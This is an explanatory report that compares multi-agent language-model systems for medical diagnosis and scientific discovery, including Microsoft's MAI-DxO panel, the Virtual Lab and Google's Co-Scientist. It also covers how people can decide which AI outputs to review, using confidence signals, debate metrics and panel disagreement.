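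### Results of the first version

The preprint's main results come from a panel played by o3. The AI results cover all 304 cases, while the 21 physicians worked only on the 56 most recent.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as the panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
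| o3 as the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the panel solved about 10 more of the 304 cases than the simple prompt did and cut the cost by 40%. The saving was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy wasn't.

Combining several panels solved about 11 more cases than using one panel. The panels work through each case independently, and another panel picks the best of their diagnoses. They may order different tests and so have different evidence, which is one of the conditions under which combining copies can help. The bill includes every test that any panel ordered, counting duplicates once. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* presents the resulting 85.5% as the best result, alongside that of physicians who each worked alone.

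The test lacks a comparison with several runs of o3 using the simple prompt and the same final selection. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 85.5% comes from having five doctors in each run and how much from having several runs. A hospital would have little reason to worry about the extra tokens, since running the model costs only about 15 cents a case.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the results. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished designing the system, and most of these appeared after the models' training data ended. The panel with no budget limit scored 83.9% on them, slightly better than on the full set. This score is also the fairer one to compare with the physicians' 19.9%.

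### What the roles contributed

The simple prompt told the model that it was a diagnostic assistant, explained how to format questions and tests, and said to ask for enough of both to reach a diagnosis. It didn't mention cost. Some of the panel's saving over the resulting $7,850 bill may therefore come merely from asking the model to save money.

The panel also came with several other instructions:

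| Instruction or step | Simple prompt | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the likely diagnoses and update them | No | Yes |
| Look for evidence against the favourite | No | Yes |
| Prefer cheaper tests | No | Yes |
| Limit each turn to five questions or three tests | No | Yes |
| Give each job to a named doctor | No | Yes |

A model can follow the first four instructions without playing a role. Since an expert label alone adds little to factual accuracy, the instructions are the more likely source of the benefit. A direct test would give one unnamed diagnostician the same instructions, including the final question about whether it is sure. Another test would remove the doctors one at a time. The preprint's five variants switch off questions or tests, add a budget or combine panels, but none removes just one doctor.

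Nori and colleagues offer some evidence for particular roles. They read various cases in which o3 gave different diagnoses with the two prompts. The panel often looked for evidence against its first idea and revised it, while o3 with the simple prompt seemed to stick to its first impressions. Nori and colleagues attribute this difference to Dr. Hypothesis's running list and Dr. Challenger's opposition. Both explanations are plausible, but the cases would look the same if the prompt had told o3 to keep a list and look for contrary evidence without naming any doctors.

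The panel included Dr. Stewardship, the role told to care about cost, with or without a budget. In the budgeted version, a separate call to a model estimated the price of each test, and the panel could cancel tests after seeing the estimates. This roughly halved the bill, from $4,735 to $2,396, and lowered accuracy by only two points. Showing a role the prices and giving it a limit can evidently save a lot of money even when the role has already been told to care about cost.

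The choice of model mattered more than the panel. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 under the same simple prompt raised accuracy by 29 points, and having o3 play the panel added another three. The panel helped other models more, by an average of 11 points, and the weakest gained the most. Nori and colleagues suggest that the panel's structure gets weaker models to do things they otherwise fail to do, such as consider rare diseases and avoid settling on a diagnosis too soon.

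The gains were statistically significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. This fits the idea that prompted roles add less to a model that already checks its own reasoning, but other reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, did gain significantly. A high starting score, which leaves less room to improve, explains the pattern about as well.

The panel also received more development than the simple prompt. Physicians helped design it, and the team refined it mainly with GPT-4.1 on the 248 older cases. Its success on hidden cases shows that the design wasn't overfitted to the older ones, but not how well the simple prompt would have done after the same amount of work.

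### The results in Science

*Science* published a later version of the study on 22 October 2026. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal's hard cases. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet.

The 2025 study had banned such materials, partly because the published cases are online and the physicians could have found the answers. The ban made the physicians look worse. If the two groups in the new study were otherwise similar, reference materials raised the physicians' accuracy by about 14 points and cut the system's lead from nearly four times their accuracy to a little over twice.

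The new study also tested more ordinary cases from the records of a US emergency department. The system scored 80% and physicians 47%. This 33-point lead was smaller than its 47-point lead over physicians with references on the hard cases. The result answers one objection to the preprint, that a system built for medical puzzles might do badly on common conditions.

The drop from 85.5% in 2025 to 83% doesn't mean the system got worse, because the earlier figure combined several panels, and the model and the configuration may both have changed. IT之家 reports that the team tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. It also reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from better underlying models, with the orchestrator adding to it. Yesil (2026), in the physician's commentary *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats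 Generalists On Hard Cases*, likewise concludes that the underlying models "still do the heavy lifting".

The two news reports disagree about the system's cost. IT之家 puts it at a half to a third of the physicians' cost, while 박 puts it at a half to a third of the cost of existing systems. The baseline matters because, in the 2025 results, the panel without a budget was 40% cheaper than o3 with the simple prompt but 60% more expensive than the physicians. The budgeted panel was more accurate and cheaper than the physicians, but so was GPT-4o with the simple prompt.

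Other researchers can now run some of the missing comparisons. Nori, Daswani and colleagues provide the code, the gatekeeper's and judge's prompts and a single-model baseline on the *SDBench* website. The journal cases require a licence and the hospital records require special access, but five invented cases are free to use. A researcher could replace the baseline's simple prompt with the panel's instructions, leave out the doctors' names and keep everything else the same.

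### The panel on other models

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GraphDx*, tested MAI-DxO with three other models on 200 cases adapted from medical exam questions and 200 based on hospital records. They propose a rival system, so they had an interest in the outcome.

With DeepSeek-V3, the panel improved accuracy on the exam cases to an average score of 8.05 out of 10, but its tests cost $2,460 per case, compared with $1,062 without a panel. In Microsoft's test with o3, by contrast, the panel saved money. One possible reason is that DeepSeek-V3 ordered far fewer tests than o3 to begin with, so a panel that encourages careful checking had few unnecessary tests to cut.

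With Llama-3.3, the panel scored only 5.38, which Tan and colleagues call a collapse. They argue that coordinating several roles through prompts requires a model that follows complicated instructions well. The panel's scores were also lower and more variable on the hospital records, perhaps because the notes were messier. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found that weaker models gain the most, but they limit that claim to "sufficiently capable" models, so these results may not contradict it. Solo Performance Prompting also worked only above a certain level of model capability.

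Rival researchers may not have tuned their version of the panel as well as the original, and the two studies used different cases. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the panel doesn't automatically transfer to a new model than that it fails on any particular one.

GraphDx moves some of the reasoning from the language model to fixed formulas. A model first builds a map that links diseases to their typical symptoms and symptoms to the tests that can confirm them. During a case, one formula raises a disease's score for each expected symptom that is present and lowers it for each one that is absent. Another ranks the tests by dividing the value of what each could reveal by 1 plus the product of its cost level and invasiveness.

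Suppose a scan has a value of 9, a cost level of 5 and an invasiveness of 1. Its rating is 9 / (1 + 5) = 1.5. A blood test with a value of 4 and a cost level of 1 gets 4 / (1 + 1) = 2, so the system recommends it first. Dr. Stewardship is supposed to make the same kind of trade-off but does it in words, and the result can change from run to run.

On the exam cases with DeepSeek-V3, GraphDx raised the share of successful diagnoses from 67.8% to 88.7% and cut the cost from $1,062 to $537. But Tan and colleagues build its map from a list of diseases, which gives it an advantage. If the list centres on the diseases in the test, GraphDx has far fewer possibilities to consider than a panel that starts with all of medicine.

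### Five specialists and 35 samples

*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026), a University of Toronto study, makes the comparison with repeated sampling that the Microsoft preprint lacks, although on an easier kind of task. For each of 570 short case descriptions, the model receives all the information at once and lists the possible diagnoses, so it doesn't have to choose questions or tests.

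The model first invents five specialists suited to the case. Each specialist assesses the case separately and lists diagnoses, and then all five read a combined list. They support or challenge its entries, question one another, reply and vote on a ranking. Finally, they add any dangerous condition they may have missed.

The main measure is recall, the share of correct diagnoses that appear on the final list. The specialists raised recall by 4 to 12 percentage points over a single answer for every model except the smallest. Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters gained 11.8 points, while the version with 1.5 billion lost 3.7. This is another sign that a model needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from such procedures.

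To separate the effect of the discussion from that of the extra computation, Coburn and colleagues had one version of Qwen-2.5 answer each case 35 times, as many answers as five specialists give over seven rounds. They combined the answers by majority vote or had the same model judge them. They also ran a single specialist for all seven rounds. They conclude that none of these reproduced the benefit of the five specialists.

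This is one of the more favourable results for role-play, because the study includes the baseline that most others leave out. But a majority vote may be a poor baseline when the measure is recall. Suppose a case has five correct diagnoses. A system that lists 10 possibilities, including four of the correct ones, has a recall of 80%, although 60% of its list is wrong. The specialists pool five lists at the start and add dangerous conditions at the end, and both steps tend to raise recall. A majority vote tends to lower it, because it drops any diagnosis that only a few samples mention. A better comparison would pool the 35 samples into a list as long as the specialists'.

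The budgets aren't quite equal either. One of the seven rounds has three parts, so the procedure takes about 40 calls if each specialist writes once at every step. It also uses more tokens than 35 fresh answers because the specialists have to read one another's text.

Coburn and colleagues report that the specialists helped most on the hardest cases, but they measured difficulty by how badly the single model had scored. Some of those scores will have been low by chance, and almost any second attempt would improve on them. Measuring difficulty with a separate set of answers would avoid this problem.

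### Physicians as designers, checkers and opponents

In Microsoft's 2025 study, physicians helped design the panel, devised the gatekeeper's rules and wrote the judge's rubric. They also checked how well the gatekeeper and judge models performed.

A group of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, some with real results and some with invented ones, for hints, unrequested findings and interpretations. They flagged eight, but after discussion decided that none had given away the diagnosis. This suggests that individual replies are unlikely to leak the diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether the invented results are, as a whole, more clear-cut than real ones.

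Physicians at Microsoft checked the judge by grading 112 diagnoses, half from the most accurate AI system and half from people. They disagreed with the judge on the correctness of only five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. The check was worthwhile because o3 was both the judge and the model behind the panel, so it might have shared the panel's mistakes or favoured its style.

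The 21 physicians who took the test had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, and the best got 41% right. They had to make requests one at a time, while the panel could make several at once. This doesn't seem to have put the physicians at a disadvantage, because when the panel also had to make single requests, its accuracy on the 56 cases stayed the same and its costs fell.

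The larger problem is that generalists rarely solve such cases alone. They would refer a patient with a suspected rare cancer to a specialist, and hospitals often have several specialists confer. The system beat generalists working alone through a text chat, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against a hospital team, which the panel is meant to imitate. Testing physicians who can use the system's suggestions would be even more useful than comparing it with a team, because hospitals would probably start by using it that way.

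The journal cases also include no patients who are healthy or have harmless complaints, so the preprint couldn't measure how often the panel diagnoses a disease in someone who doesn't have one. This matters for a system that has a built-in sceptic and tends to consider rare diseases, because most people who see a doctor with a headache don't need a brain scan. The emergency cases are more typical, but 박 describes them as admissions, which would leave out people the department examined and sent home.

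The test uses only text. The gatekeeper describes a scan in words, so someone else has already looked at the image and decided what to mention. The costs leave out pain, risk and waiting time, so the test counts only the price of a biopsy that a real doctor might put off for these reasons.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system with real patients in the hospital's emergency department and wards.

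## How much human supervision the setups need

Microsoft's panel of doctors worked through each case without human help. But physicians had helped to design it, written the rubric for its answers and checked the model that applied the rubric. How much supervision such a setup needs therefore depends on which part of the work one means. People can contribute at four stages:

- **Defining the task and roles:** someone chooses the question, the limits, the tools and the jobs that the copies do.
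- **Steering during the run:** someone follows the exchange and redirects it.
- **Checking the output:** someone works out whether the answer is right, or tests it.
- **Answering for its use:** someone takes responsibility for what happens when people act on the answer.

A setup may need almost no human steering but a lot of human checking. Two systems for biology research show how people's work can be split between the two. Both systems break open-ended research into bounded tasks, such as addressing a meeting agenda or choosing the better of two hypotheses.

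### The Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab, described by Kyle Swanson, John Pak, James Zou and colleagues in *Nature* in July 2025, is a simulated research group in which a language model plays every member. According to *The Virtual Lab*, a short introduction to the system, a human researcher first defines two agents, a principal investigator to lead the group and a scientific critic. The principal investigator then creates specialists to suit the topic. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) reports that for a COVID-19 project it created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine learning specialist.

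Zou, in *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists*, sets out the order of a team meeting:

1. The human researcher supplies an agenda.
2. The investigator opens with guidance.
3. The specialists respond in turn, and the critic comments.
4. The investigator draws the responses together and asks further questions.
5. After several rounds of steps 3 and 4, the investigator writes a summary that answers the agenda.

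The system can also run several meetings in parallel, and the investigator then merges their answers. This is like drawing several independent answers from a model, except that the investigator writes a combined answer instead of counting votes.

The task was to design proteins that bind to the spike protein of new variants of the virus. The agents chose nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, because their size makes them easier to model. They started from four known nanobodies and wrote code that linked three existing programs. One program estimated how plausible each mutation was, another predicted how the nanobody and the spike would fit together, and the third estimated how strongly they would bind. A weighted score determined which mutants went on to the next round.

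This produced 92 designs, which Pak's laboratory tested. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), reports the results. Bacteria produced more than 90% of the designs as soluble proteins, so the mutations had rarely ruined the molecule. Two designs gained new binding. One bound to the variants JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original Wuhan strain. The other bound to JN.1, which its parent molecule could not do, and bound to the Wuhan strain better than the parent did.

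Two successes in 92 is about 2%. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how many a human team would have found with the same three programs. Binding is only the first requirement for a treatment. Kim and colleagues list what remains to be tested, including whether the nanobodies stop the virus from infecting cells and whether they are safe.

### What one per cent of the words can decide

People wrote about 1% of the words in the Virtual Lab's conversations, according to *With no need for sleep or food*, an account from Biohub, the research centre where Pak works. Stanford University instead reports Zou's estimate that people intervene about 1% of the time. Both figures are poor measures of how much people influenced the result, because a 50-word agenda can determine what the agents discuss for the next 5,000 words.

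People made most of the decisions at the start and end of the project. They chose the problem, ruled out ideas that would be too expensive to test, wrote the agendas and gave the agents the software they asked for. They also ran the experiments and fed the results back. Kim and colleagues note that the quality of the output depends heavily on how people write the agendas, and compare this task to designing an experiment. To measure this contribution, researchers could give the same system agendas from an expert and from a beginner and compare the designs.

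Pak's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) reports that a laboratory's scientists also have to pick from the agents' recommendations, because the agents don't know what equipment the laboratory has or what interests its staff. Swanson says the agents could also miss context and suggest impractical experiments.

The simulated critic took over some of the checking. Zou told Biohub that it was "quite essential" and reduced the number of invented claims. Kim and colleagues report that critics caught mistakes in code and reasoning, while groups of generic agents repeated work and often failed to settle on a strategy. But Swanson told The Stanford Daily that the agents were "too agreeable with each other". A critic may find bugs and still leave a weak plan unchallenged, so having one is not a good reason to drop human review of the plan.

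Every meeting has a transcript that people can review, but reading them all takes time. If a project produced 100,000 words and people wrote 1,000 of them, reading the other 99,000 at 250 words a minute would take more than six and a half hours. Zou says the agents have held hundreds of discussions by the time he finishes his morning coffee. At that rate, people can read only some of the transcripts.

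### Co-Scientist and its tournament

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. Its developers shared early results in 2025, and Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, give a fuller account. A scientist states a goal and any constraints in ordinary language, and can add ideas or feedback during the run. Copies of Google's Gemini model then do the work in several roles. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the main ones:

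- The Generation agent proposes hypotheses.
- The Reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a journal's referee would.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate.
- The Evolution agent combines and improves the leading hypotheses.

The comparisons are used to give each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. A hypothesis gains points when it wins, and more if its opponent is highly rated. In the standard version, a lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of about 76%.

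Gottweis and colleagues tested the roles by changing or removing them. Without a search tool, the Reflection agent let through hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. A debate prompt made the Ranking agent's order more accurate and less dependent on which hypothesis came first. The Reflection agent benefited from access to outside information, so its result is little evidence about the value of a reviewing role by itself.

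Ratings rose steadily during a run, on average, across 203 research goals. But the ratings come from a model's judgments, so they show only that later hypotheses were better at winning the tournament. The researchers also asked experts to rank the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The experts' preference was slight, since random rankings would give every system an average of 2.5. The experts rated Co-Scientist's outputs 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

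### What the scientists selected and tested

The laboratory results are more impressive, but they also depend on human selection. In one project, Co-Scientist searched for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates to test, based on how the drugs might affect the disease. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

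The system and the specialists together produced that 60% success rate. Nobody knows how many of the 25 rejected candidates would have worked. Testing five drugs drawn at random from the same 30 would help separate the value of the system's ranking from that of the specialists' choice.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts reviewed the candidates and selected three, although Gottweis and colleagues describe this as a test without oversight. One of the three, KIRA6, worked. The table shows the concentration that halved cell viability, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

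| Cells | KIRA6 concentration |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 nanomolar |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 nanomolar |
| TK6, not leukaemia | 180 nanomolar |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 nanomolar |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 nanomolar |

Two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive to KIRA6 than the TK6 control cells were, although the researchers emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the controls. A dose strong enough to treat those two leukaemias might do more damage to healthy cells. An AI reviewer that read only the hypothesis could not have detected this.

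*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared Co-Scientist's choices of drug targets for liver scarring with a scientist's. Co-Scientist suggested three targets, and Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, chose two others after reading the literature. The team tested drugs against all five on miniature livers grown from human cells. Drugs for two of Co-Scientist's targets reduced scarring, while drugs for both of Peltz's failed.

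The comparison is striking but very small. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the five targets, both would have been among the AI's three 30% of the time. People had also narrowed the search beforehand by asking specifically about chemical changes that control which genes are active. The AI's proposals still needed testing, since the drug for its third target did not reduce scarring and was toxic to the cells.

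Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts another case, in which the scientists already had the answer. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade studying how a family of genetic elements that carry antibiotic resistance spreads between species of bacteria. Before they published, Penadés gave Co-Scientist the question. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the top one matched the team's finding. Penadés could tell it was right because his team had already done the experiments. A laboratory without those results would still have needed experiments to choose between the five plausible explanations.

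### Confidence as a warning sign

People can't check everything, so it would help to know which outputs are most likely to be wrong. One possible signal is the probability a model assigns to each token as it writes. Low probabilities mean that many other tokens were almost as likely, and the model may have been uncertain.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tested this on essay scoring. A constructor argued for a range of scores using evidence from the essay, and an auditor looked for weaknesses and gaps. GPT-4o-mini played both roles. GPT-5-mini then read each response and flagged serious failures, such as invented evidence, major contradictions or breaking the rules of the assigned role.

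The researchers used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated flagged responses from the rest. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged response has lower confidence than a randomly chosen unflagged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose two flagged responses have confidences of 0.70 and 0.82, and three unflagged ones have 0.78, 0.88 and 0.91. There are six ways to pair a flagged response with an unflagged one, and the flagged response has lower confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

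The figure was 0.804 for the constructor and 0.634 for the auditor. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses have serious failures and a person has time to read the 200 with the lowest confidence. If confidence follows bell curves of the same width for responses with and without serious failures, the person would find about 58 of the constructor's failures and about 34 of the auditor's. Reading 200 at random would find about 20.

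The auditor's average token probability was about 0.05 lower than the constructor's through the middle of its responses. Keramati and colleagues suggest that an argument in favour follows a more predictable path, while a critic has many possible objections to choose from. Low confidence may therefore be normal for a critic, which makes it less useful as a warning. The auditor's failures are harder to detect than the constructor's, which is a problem for a designer who relies on the auditor to catch the constructor's mistakes.

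These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers tried many ways of summarising confidence, such as averaging it over the first or last part of a response, and reported the best one for each role. Another AI model flagged the failures, and no human confirmed them. The results cover only essay scoring with one pair of models, so confidence may be a better or worse guide in mathematics or medicine.

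### Diagnosing a debate by its process

Another approach looks at how a group reached its answer. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, work at Virginia Tech on debates about politics and city planning, where there is often no right answer to check. They calculate four measures from a transcript:

- **Engagement** is how much the agents change their positions, with each change weighted by the quality of the reasons for it. On a scale from −2 to +2, an agent that moves from +2 to 0 with reasons rated 0.8 adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to the total before averaging.
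- **Responsiveness** is how often agents move towards the others' earlier positions for good reasons.
- **Influence asymmetry** is how far one agent dominates. It is 0 when all have equal influence and 1 when one agent has all of it. For three agents with 80%, 10% and 10% of the influence, it is about 0.42.
- **Balance** is low when disagreement collapses in a single round or keeps swinging back and forth.

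People compared 60 pairs of debates on each subject and chose the better discussion in each pair. The average of the four measures picked the same debate 70% to 75% of the time, and an AI judge did so 56% to 63% of the time. Whether the agents reached consensus matched people's choices 51% to 57% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. However, people had been told to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are nearly the same qualities the measures capture. The result shows that the measures match those ideas fairly well, but not that people would have cared about them without being told to.

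A test on 100 exam questions with known answers is closer to what a supervisor needs. The combined measures correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When most agents started out wrong, high-scoring debates ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for low-scoring ones.

Part of that gap arises because a group that starts out wrong can recover only if somebody changes an answer, and changing answers raises the engagement score. A supervisor also doesn't know which groups started out wrong. On some measures, accuracy levelled off or fell at very high scores. Pitre and colleagues present the measures as a way to avoid trusting a debate just because it sounds coherent, and warn that a good score does not guarantee a correct outcome.

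### Checking only the disagreements

The simplest signal for choosing which cases a human should review is whether the members of a panel agree. In an invented example, a panel answers 1,000 cases. Its answers are wrong in 40 of the 800 cases where the members agree (5%) and in 80 of the 200 where they split (40%). The table assumes that a human reviewer recognises every error.

| What people check | Reviews | Errors found | Errors left |
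|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 200 cases at random | 200 | 24 | 96 |
| All split cases | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| All split cases and 50 agreed ones at random | 250 | 82.5 on average | 37.5 on average |
| Everything | 1,000 | 120 | 0 |

Checking the cases where the panel disagrees finds more than three times as many errors as checking the same number of cases at random. But it can't find the other 40 errors, because reviewers never see those cases. This is a realistic worry for any panel whose members tend to make the same mistakes.

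The random check of 50 agreed cases is meant to estimate how many agreed cases are wrong. It finds only 2.5 errors on average, so it hardly reduces the total. The estimate is rough, because the sample has about a 7% chance of containing no errors, and even a clean sample is compatible with an error rate of around 6%, or 48 errors in the 800 cases. A tighter estimate requires checking more cases or combining the results of many batches.

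The sample is also more useful if it comes from all the agreed cases, not just those that look suspicious. A reviewer who checks only low-confidence agreement may find more errors per hour but can't use the result to estimate the error rate in the rest.

### Reviewers who trust the argument

Real reviewers make mistakes, unlike the perfect reviewer in the table, and reading a panel's written reasons may make their judgments worse. The clearest evidence comes from the debate experiments. A single AI adviser made people more confident but no more accurate, and human advisers who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

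None of these people were reviewing a panel's output, so the 40% may not carry over exactly, but it can illustrate how much over-trust could matter. If persuasive reasons lead the reviewer in the invented example to accept 40% of the wrong answers among the split cases, the reviewer finds 48 errors instead of 80. After 200 reviews, 72 of the original 120 errors remain.

Showing the reviewer the opposing case is one partial remedy, since people who read a debate in the Buenos Aires study became more accurate. But a panel that agrees has no opposing case to show, and a summary reporting that five experts agree may give the reviewer even less reason to look further. It would be sensible to have reviewers record their own answer before they read the panel's, at least for the random sample, because the sample can't be used to estimate hidden errors if the reviewer simply accepts them. This takes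 more time per case and only works when the reviewer can answer the question.

### The cost of an error and the cost of a check

If a reviewer catches every error, a case is worth checking when the chance of an error times its cost is greater than the cost of the review. Suppose a review in the example costs $10. Checking a split case is worthwhile if an error costs more than $25, because 0.4 × $25 = $10. Checking an agreed case is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $200. If an error costs $100, people should check all the split cases but only a random sample of the agreed ones. If it costs $1,000, they should check everything. If a reviewer catches only half the errors, both thresholds double, because each review prevents half as much harm on average.

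The calculation needs an estimate of the error rate, which comes from the random sample. It also assumes that someone can add up the harms in money. When an error may not be easy to correct later, as with a wrong dose but not a wrong tag on a photograph, a person has to check the answer before anyone acts on it.

A good external check, such as a proof checker or a set of code tests, reduces how much people have to check themselves. But it can increase the work of defining the task, because they have to get the formal statement or the tests right.

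Laboratory tests are external checks too, but they are slow and expensive. Google DeepMind describes this as a bottleneck, since AI systems produce hypotheses much faster than scientists can test them, and cells take time to grow even in an automated laboratory. This makes the reviewing and ranking roles very important, because they determine which few hypotheses get tested. Testing can catch a bad hypothesis that ranks highly, but not a good one in 31st place if the scientists see only the top 30. Occasionally testing a lower-ranked candidate would be the equivalent of the random sample.

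Google DeepMind tells users of Co-Scientist that they are responsible for any decisions they make with its outputs. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse, both say a scientist would always be in the loop. The opinion article *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* argues that being present is not enough, and that the harder problem is staying meaningfully engaged with systems that are increasingly difficult to understand.

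Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim on the tenth page of an output can invalidate the whole output. Finding that claim may take a scientist with deep expertise in the subject. A laboratory that uses such a system because it lacks one can still accept formal responsibility for the result but has no good way to tell whether it should.
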